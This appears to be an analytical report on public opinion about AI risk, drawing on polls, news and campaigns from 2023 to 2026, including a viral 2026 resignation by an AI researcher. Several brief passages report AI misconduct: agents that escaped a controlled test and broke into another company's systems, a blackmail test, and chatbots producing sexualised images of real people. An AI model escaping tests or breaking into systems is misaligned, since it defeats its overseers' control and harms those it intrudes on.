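In 2023, the most persuasive signatories of the extinction statement were the people building the technology. Three of them, the chief executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, did not sign the 2025 statement. Max Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting them to agree. He thought they were stuck in a race and could stop only if the government stepped in.

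Conservatives took their place. Besides Bannon and Beck, the signatories included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. Scientists, left-leaning campaigners and Democrats such as the former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. The conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA reported on the statement. The organisers had tried to win over Trump's movement, so the list shows whom they managed to recruit and isn't a sample of opinion.

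The members of this coalition had a common opponent but mostly different reasons for opposing it. Religious conservatives tended to talk about human dignity and the family, unions about jobs, and the left about the power of large companies. Some of the people who wanted to ban superintelligence also had more immediate complaints. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his comment on the statement, objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Hilgartner and Bosk predicted that a problem would return under new definitions, and AI risk returned to public attention in 2025 under several definitions at once.

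The new allies also divided the right. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer. In 2023 a Republican who worried about AI could blame Biden's government for doing too little, but now Bannon was attacking the policy of a president he had worked for.

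But conservative voters don't seem to have followed these leaders, and most of the new public concern at the time came from liberals. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, down nine points from 2023, while the share of Democrats had risen steadily to 51%. Answers to YouGov's question about extinction show a similar pattern.

### GPT-5 and talk of a bubble

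Sceptics thought the warnings were badly timed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Many users found it only a modest improvement, and some demanded the old model back. By October, investors were worrying openly about an AI bubble, and mathematicians were mocking an OpenAI researcher for saying ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found existing solutions online. If progress was levelling off, a story about superintelligence in 2027 looked silly to sceptics, and warnings about it looked like a way to attract investors.

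The sceptics had good reason to doubt individual claims, because companies did exaggerate, and a warning from someone who is raising money deserves some suspicion. The bubble argument is weaker, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works. Many internet companies went bankrupt in 2000, and the internet still transformed the economy. As Tegmark told O'Brien, plenty of AI was overhyped, but it had still improved faster over the previous four years than most people predicted. One disappointing release was weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

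Disappointment with GPT-5 did not obviously calm the public. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, eleven weeks after the model's release, a majority thought AI would probably destroy humanity, which would be surprising if the sceptics had convinced the public. A single poll can't show whether fear had dipped in between.

### Why did concern come back when it did?

Better AI models are a possible cause, and the timing fits reasonably well. Reasoning models had spread since late 2024, and the blackmail test made the news in May. But models also improved during 2024, when fear was falling, and most people never used the best ones. If better models frightened the public, it was probably through stories about strange behaviour and through the people who built them.

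Daily use is a weaker explanation, because it had also been growing throughout 2024 and people who used chatbots generally liked them. In the October poll, 58% of adults had tried one. Of those, 40% described the experience as mostly positive and 15% as mostly negative. Yet 47% of all adults expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity, and 10% expected it to be mostly good. Other people's use of AI may have mattered more than their own, since 59% said they saw AI-made content too often and 56% had been fooled by it at least once.

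Worries about work and family explain the coalition better than they explain the rise in fear of extinction. In 2023, most Americans already expected AI to destroy jobs, though Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share grew after the spring of 2025. The first widely reported lawsuit that blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's death came in August 2025, after YouGov had recorded the rise in fear of extinction. These worries gave politicians a reason to act and people who already disliked AI a reason to listen to someone like Yudkowsky.

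Organised campaigning clearly shaped the autumn, but it can't have directly caused much of the spring's rise. Six per cent of American adults is roughly 15 million people. Even if every early visitor to the *AI 2027* website had been American and had left worried, they would account for well under a tenth of that. The scenario could only have had a large effect through the journalists, podcasters and politicians who repeated it. The most likely explanation for the spring's rise is therefore that unsettling news about models and a company boss's warning about jobs reached a public that was already uneasy.

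Money didn't guarantee attention either. Later in the year, the team behind the *AI 2027* video spent slightly more on another one, about how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had come to call itself "MechaHitler". By December it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the first. The second video had been out for about three months less, but 80,000 Hours noted that new views of both had largely tailed off, and that the first still got more views on most days even after the second launched.

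## Why did a resignation in September 2026 reach more people than earlier warnings?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post received more than 150 million views within two days. Far better-known people had given similar warnings since 2023, but none of their posts with a published view count came close.

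By September much of the public was already angry about AI, and events over the summer had made the warning easier to believe. But both were also true in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development, and politicians reacted much less. Coxon's post was blunter than the letter, and a senior colleague confirmed it almost immediately, but luck probably explains much of the rest of the difference in reaction.

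### The post and the first week

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone, and said he was leaving the industry.

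Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. (Stanciuc dates the reply to the following day, but the timestamps encoded in the two posts' ID numbers on X are only 83 minutes apart.) Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

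The story then spread beyond the technology press. Coxon gave a round of interviews, including one with the television journalist Anderson Cooper, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, recalls that an arts reporter in her group chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

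Politicians responded within about 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried a year earlier to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, and Andy Burnham told the House of Commons that AI posed "risks to national security".

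Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a long essay that asked the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Neither Amodei nor Altman had signed the 2023 pause letter or the 2025 statement against superintelligence, so their support for a slowdown was a change. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

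### Five warnings compared

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings from inside the industry. The table adds Forlini's later count for Coxon.

| Warning | Claim | Known reach | Public conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | General AI may be much closer than he had thought, with a 10–20% chance of catastrophe | No figure | ChatGPT was five months old, and data centres were not a political issue |
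| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | 6.1 million views | Pollsters hardly tracked opposition to data centres |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Opinion was turning against data centres |
| More than 1,100 employees, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | No figure | Most people opposed data centres, and OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test |
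| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | More than 150 million views in two days | Much the same as in July |

Coxon's post therefore got about 150 times as many views as Sharma's in roughly the same time. Sharma had also worked at Anthropic, on its safeguards team. The comparison with Leike is less exact because the period his figure covers is unclear. The earlier figures come from a *Fortune* article whose journalists used generative AI as a research tool, although an editor checked the article. View counts are also a rough measure of attention, but the gap is too large for any plausible error to explain.

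Coxon told people that AI could kill them within about four years, which they could understand without knowing anything about OpenAI. Leike mainly complained about his employer's priorities, so Lichtenberg goes too far in calling their posts "nearly identical". Hinton's warning in 2023 was also grave, but he saw the danger to humanity as further off.

### Anger about data centres

Companies train and run AI in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. These use a lot of electricity, and many Americans expect them to raise household bills. Polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that the public turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Americans had been split about evenly three ways before then, and a majority was opposed afterwards.

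A survey from the same two months found slightly less opposition. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 49% of 1,330 American adults opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% did neither. Opponents outnumbered supporters among both Democrats (57% to 17%) and Republicans (38% to 28%).

Public opinion of AI was also worsening. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, in which 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. A Fox News (2026) poll in April found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed AI unfavourably, though 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably.

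Opposition to data centres kept growing over the summer. By September, at least 71% of respondents in both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls opposed a data centre in their area, making data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry but moved to pause or restrict it.

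This anger probably helped Coxon's post spread. Someone who thinks AI companies are raising their electricity bill has a reason to share a post that calls those companies irresponsible, even if they have never thought about extinction. The anger also helps explain why politicians of both parties responded so quickly, with midterm elections due on 3 November.

But disliking data centres is different from worrying about extinction. In the poll that Jain reported, taken about three months after opinion turned, very few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Opposition was also already high when the July letter came out. Anger can explain why a warning had a better chance in 2026 than in 2024, but not why this one succeeded.

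### More capable models and an escape

AI had also become more impressive and more worrying. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model was skilled at hacking. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face's systems without either company knowing at first.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points to that incident and to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He thinks such events made people outside the industry start to wonder whether they should care about AI. He believes earlier warnings had mostly failed to spread beyond the small community that already agreed with them.

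The break-in was especially useful for explaining loss of control. In 2015 or 2023, people had to describe what a future system might do, but after the break-in they could describe something that had happened and that, as Forlini notes, would be a crime if a person did it. The break-in didn't show that AI would kill everyone. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

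The timing fits quite well, since Sharma resigned before Mythos and the break-in, and Coxon resigned after both. The July letter again doesn't fit. Its signatories were responding to reports of the escape and included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. If credibility were enough, the letter should have reached at least as many people as a post by someone almost nobody had heard of.

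The letter may have reached fewer people because of its form. It asked the government to support certain tools, a request that is hard to picture and easy to put off. It also had over a thousand signatories and no obvious central figure, whereas Coxon had resigned and could explain why on television.

### A confirmed warning and a prepared press

In his reply, Hubinger, who was responsible for alignment research at the company and was staying in his job, agreed with the man who was leaving. The earlier resignations had lacked that kind of support. When Leike left OpenAI, readers could treat his complaint as one side of a dispute.

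Similar estimates were already public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Most people had apparently never noticed. Axios also suggests that researchers and the public heard the figure differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but passengers who heard that estimate from an aircraft maker's head of safety would take it literally and get off the plane.

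Hubinger could confirm what he and his colleagues believed, but his agreement was much weaker evidence that they were right. Coxon published no documents and described no specific wrongdoing. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was not blowing the whistle on anything. Forlini agreed that regulators needed specifics, but thought a vague post might encourage other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first.

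The post's lack of detail may even have helped it spread, since it contained no technical claims for reporters to check or readers to dispute. Headlines then overstated its claim. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, whereas Coxon had written only that people in the industry thought it could. Marcus did value the post as testimony about what staff at the two companies were thinking.

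Coxon also had help with publicity. Lambert reports that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and suspects that he told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share his post. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and doesn't think it was a political campaign, since nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

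Others thought the post had spread as part of a plot. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had shared the post in its first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show it. Thayer linged those people to funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who partly funds another of the networks, are both Anthropic investors. Thayer also thought it suspicious that Sanders's proposal followed so closely. Musk agreed and called the episode a "psy op".

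Thayer may well be right about the early sharing, but people who fear extinction would share such a post without instructions. The same networks existed when Leike and Sharma resigned, and neither of their posts spread as widely. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, so he would be an odd choice to promote it. Within days, Musk also endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with his accusation.

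Some of the attacks were about Coxon himself. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) stresses that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Marcus points out that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus also found no real evidence for claims that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Bode's stronger objection is that the press was so absorbed by doomsday that it neglected the collapse of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public from companies.

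### Luck

Lichtenberg also suggests that the post may have been unremarkable, since an almost arbitrary event can set off an availability cascade. Of two similar early posts, only one might reach a few influential accounts at the right moment. The size of Coxon's audience would then be weak evidence about the quality of his argument.

The view counts of the earlier posts are consistent with luck playing a large part. Leike was far more senior than Sharma and got about six times as many views, but Coxon was less senior than Leike and got about 25 times as many as he did. Lambert's remark that nobody saw it coming also suggests luck, because if planning had determined the result, the planners should have had some idea of what to expect.

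Luck and favourable conditions may both have contributed. An audience that already distrusts AI companies is easier to alarm, so more posts have a chance of spreading widely, though nobody can predict which ones will. Hubinger's quick reply then gave people another reason to share this one. Nobody can determine how many of the 150 million views came from each cause, because we can't observe how far the post would have spread without his reply.

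Under Kuran and Sunstein's theory, people who had joined in mainly to protect their reputations should have sounded less worried in an anonymous survey. Pollsters ran several that month, and respondents still sounded worried. This counts against social pressure as the main cause, but people may have formed their opinions by copying what others seemed to think.

### What the September polls found

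The first large American poll came five days after the post. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results:

- 17% thought it "almost certain"
- 20% thought the risk "significant"
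- 26% thought it moderate

In total, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, by 70% to 60%. Among all respondents, 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to keep going for the benefits. About half believed that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

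The 63% figure warrants some caution because the question gave no time frame and respondents could interpret "moderate risk" in very different ways. No earlier poll used the same wording, so nobody can tell how many respondents had changed their minds that week.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, is more useful because it asked about attention and repeated a question from earlier months. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but half that share would still be a large audience for a policy argument.

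Concern changed little by comparison. In the poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was a "new high", but the series began only in March, and the rise was no larger than the poll's margin of error. On this evidence, the Coxon affair drew attention to a danger without making many more people dislike AI. But the question covers only AI's current impact, so it could miss a rise in fear about the future.

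Asked to choose in the same poll, 73% of respondents said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and only 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It recruits its panel at random, so this is probably the most reliable of the month's polls described here. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

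About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) seemed to share both concerns. He mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

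Neither party was in a good position to use the issue. Two thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job and only 23% trusted the Democrats more.

The partisan gap was wider on some questions. In a survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), so most Republican voters did not yet share Cruz's alarm.

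A YouGov tracker in Britain comes closer to measuring attention. It asks people to name, in their own words, the news story they have heard most about. On 6–7 September, just before Coxon's post, 16% named the natural disasters in Nepal, 14% the controversy over the Reform UK party's funding, and 6% immigration. AI was not among the leading stories YouGov highlighted.

British concern was already high in December 2025, when 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. That had not been enough to make AI risk a top news story. On 10 September, YouGov's *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The wording is starker than in December but still vague about likelihood, since people can call something realistic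 and also think it very improbable. Shortly afterwards, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### Did attention last into the autumn?

There is little evidence from October to December. AP-NORC published its poll on 8 October but had finished the interviews in September, so the poll shows only that concern was high nearly three weeks after the post. AP-NORC did not ask how closely people were following the subject.

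AI stayed in politics. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that data centres had taken a prominent role in major election races. But this kept AI in general in the news more than the risk of extinction, and voters can oppose a data centre without having an opinion about superintelligence. AI also faced strong competition for attention from the election and from a crisis in the Gulf, where there were explosions in the Saudi capital on the day the poll came out.

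British reporting also moved towards more familiar complaints. On 2 October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. A later YouGov article, *Britons are concerned about AI*, singled out privacy and trust as worries and found that half of Britons were using AI every week.

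## What do people mean by "AI risk", and how has that changed?

Privacy, one of the worries Britons raised in October 2026, already troubled people before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022 the Pew Research Center reported that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI, when explaining why in their own words, mentioned lost jobs, privacy, machines surpassing human skills and a loss of human connection. Someone who worries about machines surpassing people may be thinking of extinction, or may just dislike the idea of being outdone.

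The answers had shifted a little by June 2025, when 57% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI's risks to society were high. People with a negative view most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Among those who rated the risks as high, 11% mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and only 9% mentioned lost jobs, according to New Space Economy. Many more people expected job losses, but Pew had asked for the main reason behind their rating, so most gave just one.

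Some pollsters define "risk" in the question itself. A question that Research!America (2026) has tracked since 2020 describes AI's risks as "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data", which gives people worried about superintelligence no good way to answer.

Most people have probably never used "AI risk" to mean mainly extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) reviews earlier research and finds that people tend to worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. It also cites an argument that awareness of existential risk comes more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. This fits the waves of 2014 and 2023, which depended heavily on a few well-known people.

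### Harms in the news, 2022–2024

News coverage had a similar balance. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a database of online news for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related keywords. After removing blogs and corporate sites and losing many articles to paywalls, they had the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

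| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

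The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Economic harms appeared in 25.3% of the articles, over three times as many as existential ones. Existential risk was more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and more common in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%). It appeared in under 3% of all the articles about AI in the collection.

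The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 effects by hand, and GPT-4o put about 15% of these in a plainly wrong category. The study kept only the six categories that the model could identify reasonably well. It also missed most paywalled newspapers and everything published in other languages. Its biggest limitation here is that it pools almost three years of news, so it can't show whether existential risk took up much more of the coverage in spring 2023. Even if coverage did peak then, existential risk was still far behind jobs, fakes and privacy over the whole period.

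### Jobs

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers surveyed by Gallup worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The question covers technology in general, but AI seems the only likely cause of such a rise between 2025 and 2026.

Many more people expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs than fear for their own. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot, 2026). AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs (Pew Research Center, 2025).

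In 2025, layoffs at Amazon and Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs gave journalists a reason to cover AI and job loss, but unemployment statistics had not yet shown much effect. Pay may not be the only thing at stake. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups in which people often talked about respect and about being replaceable. People can feel replaceable while still employed, so this fear can arise before job losses appear in the statistics.

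### Children

Lawsuits made harm to children a prominent meaning of "AI risk". In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, a service where users talked to invented characters. She said her son had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT.

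Reporters could quote the conversations, interview the parents and ask the companies to respond. Parents from both families testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Two months later, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle the Florida case, so no court decided whether its chatbot had caused the boy's death.

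The worry was common before the second lawsuit. In a survey of five countries in June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 69% of parents were worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship. They also compared Google searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI suicide" rose after each widely reported death, and by far the most in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then, after staying close to zero despite the open letters and the Bletchley summit.

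Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that one family's tragedy did more to interest people in regulation than years of warnings about extinction. This is plausible, but searches for "AI extinction" also rose that August. Perhaps people who read about one danger then looked up another. A change in Google's sampling could also make several terms jump together, and the study does not report whether unrelated terms jumped too.

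### Deepfakes

Deepfakes became prominent in 2024 partly because it was a year of major elections. It began with a fake recording of President Biden's voice in New Hampshire. Twenty technology companies promised in February to combat deceptive AI content about elections. Fakes did not obviously decide any major result, though many people had expected a flood of them. Meta said afterwards that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

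The other reason was sexual images. In January 2024, fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. Most victims of such images were not famous, and some were schoolgirls whose classmates had made the pictures. In May 2025 President Trump signed a law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused an international outcry by producing sexualised pictures of real women and children on request.

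Journalists seem to have written more about political deception than about sexual deepfakes. In the news study, 18.5% of the articles on harm dealt with deception and manipulation, especially in politics. Only 8.3% fell under content safety, a category that includes sexual deepfakes, hate speech and instructions for making weapons. Allaham and colleagues found the low figure surprising, given how badly such material hurts its victims. An election affects every reader, which may explain some of the difference.

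### Do people fear AI or the people who use it?

Some AI risks, such as deepfakes, come from people who want to deceive or humiliate someone, and others come from systems that escape human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in September 2026 which kind worried them more. Of those surveyed, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Misuse was the more common fear even in the month Jacob Coxon resigned, after a summer of news about agents that had escaped a test.

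Respondents who feared both had to choose, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 40% of respondents had that concern but didn't choose autonomous agents as the greater danger. Some of them may imagine a terrorist with an AI-designed virus when they hear that AI could kill everyone. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton worry about that too, but a poll on "human survival" doesn't measure fear of losing control of AI in particular.

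Two common worries do not fit Quinnipiac's question well, because neither a company that replaces its staff with AI nor a chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager is trying to harm humanity.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears covers a much longer list. In the spring of 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Only corrupt officials and another world war ranked above AI's effect on politics. Pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* reported that more than half of respondents feared harm to politics and almost half feared harm to the economy. Fears about AI and the environment, work and personal relationships ranked between 19th and 25th. The environment had appeared in under 2% of the articles on harm between 2022 and 2024,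 but data centres had become a political issue since then.

AI's first appearance in Chapman's top ten is weaker evidence of growing fear than it seems, because the entries on politics and the economy seem to be new and nobody knows how high they would have ranked a year earlier. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) listed only one entry under "Artificial Intelligence", about replacing people in the workforce. It frightened 49.2% of respondents, up from 46.8% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024).

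*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) overstates the survey's results. Chapman counts how many people are afraid or very afraid of each thing, so a higher rank means that more people have a fear, not that they feel it more strongly. None of the AI fears in these reports is about extinction, so the survey can't show how that fear compares with the others. It shows that by the spring, before Coxon's post and the break-in at Hugging Face, many Americans thought of AI as a danger to institutions as well as to their own jobs.

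### Did concrete harms replace extinction?

People seem to have added worries about concrete harms to their fear of extinction rather than replacing it. Both fears rose in 2026, when workers became more afraid for their jobs and more Americans named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction.

The two trends come from different surveys, so they don't prove that the same people hold both fears. But in the experiments, headlines about extinction didn't reduce concern about present harms, which makes it more likely that many people hold both. Pew's figure for general unease about AI has also barely moved since 2023, possibly because many of the new worries belong to people who were already uneasy.

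Extinction made up a small part of news coverage of AI harms between 2022 and 2024, so there was little coverage of it for other subjects to displace.

### Which harms move people to act?

Having several meanings of AI risk to choose from, campaigners have to decide which to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want strong rules against catastrophic risks, argue that the way to get them is to talk about jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor subject for a campaign:

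- People avoid reminders of their own death, and often respond to them by clinging to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 random sets of four. People picked which message in each set was the strongest reason to do something such as sign a petition, and which was the weakest. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

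A forced choice like this ranks the messages but doesn't show how much effect each one has, so a message that comes last can still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The respondents also only said what would move them. Finally, an average hides the few very committed people who can be enough to start a protest movement, unlike a petition, which needs many mildly interested people.

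The focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules made for one harm can guard against others. A government that responds to teenage suicides with safety tests, outside audits and legal liability could use the same tools on dangerous models. They admit that the government might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would not reduce the risk of extinction.

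Events in September 2026 challenged the claim that such warnings "struggle to capture attention". Coxon's post about extinction drew a great deal of attention, even if people generally avoid reminders of death, and politicians responded by discussing superintelligence itself rather than jobs or children.

Part of the paper's argument still holds, however. Coxon's warning was much less abstract than the warnings the paper criticises, and it reached a public that was already angry at AI companies for more ordinary reasons. The paper was also mainly about action rather than views. The clearest public mobilisation of 2026 was against data centres, and electricity bills were not among the six themes in the message test.

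## Do films and television raise attention to AI risk?

Campaigners who doubt that open letters can mobilise the public sometimes hope that films can. Trippenbach and colleagues list several that they think succeeded, including *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 climate documentary.

No film or series since 2014 seems to have started a wave of public attention to AI risk. There is fairly good evidence that films give journalists a reason to write about AI risk and supply the images and words people use to talk about it. The claim that a film can alarm a powerful viewer is based on a few anecdotes.

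### Release dates

If films started waves, attention should rise soon after a prominent release. The dates don't fit.

| Title | Release | Attention at the time |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* | January 2015 (UK) | The first wave was eight months old |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Terminator Genisys* | Spring and summer 2015 | Hawking, Musk and Gates had already given their warnings |
| *Westworld* | October 2016 | Killer-robot language was past its peak share of AI news |
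| *Slaughterbots* | November 2017 | That share stayed below its 2015 level |
| *M3GAN* | January 2023 | Searches about existential risk rose steeply only in the spring |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | July 2023 | Those searches were falling back |
| *The AI Doc* | March 2026 in cinemas, September 2026 on Netflix | The fourth wave began a week before the Netflix release |

*Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a young programmer into helping it escape, opened in Britain ten days after the open letter of January 2015. The film and that year's two blockbusters may have helped sustain public attention to AI risk. Killer-robot language peaked that year, but July's letter against autonomous weapons explains the peak at least as well as the films do.

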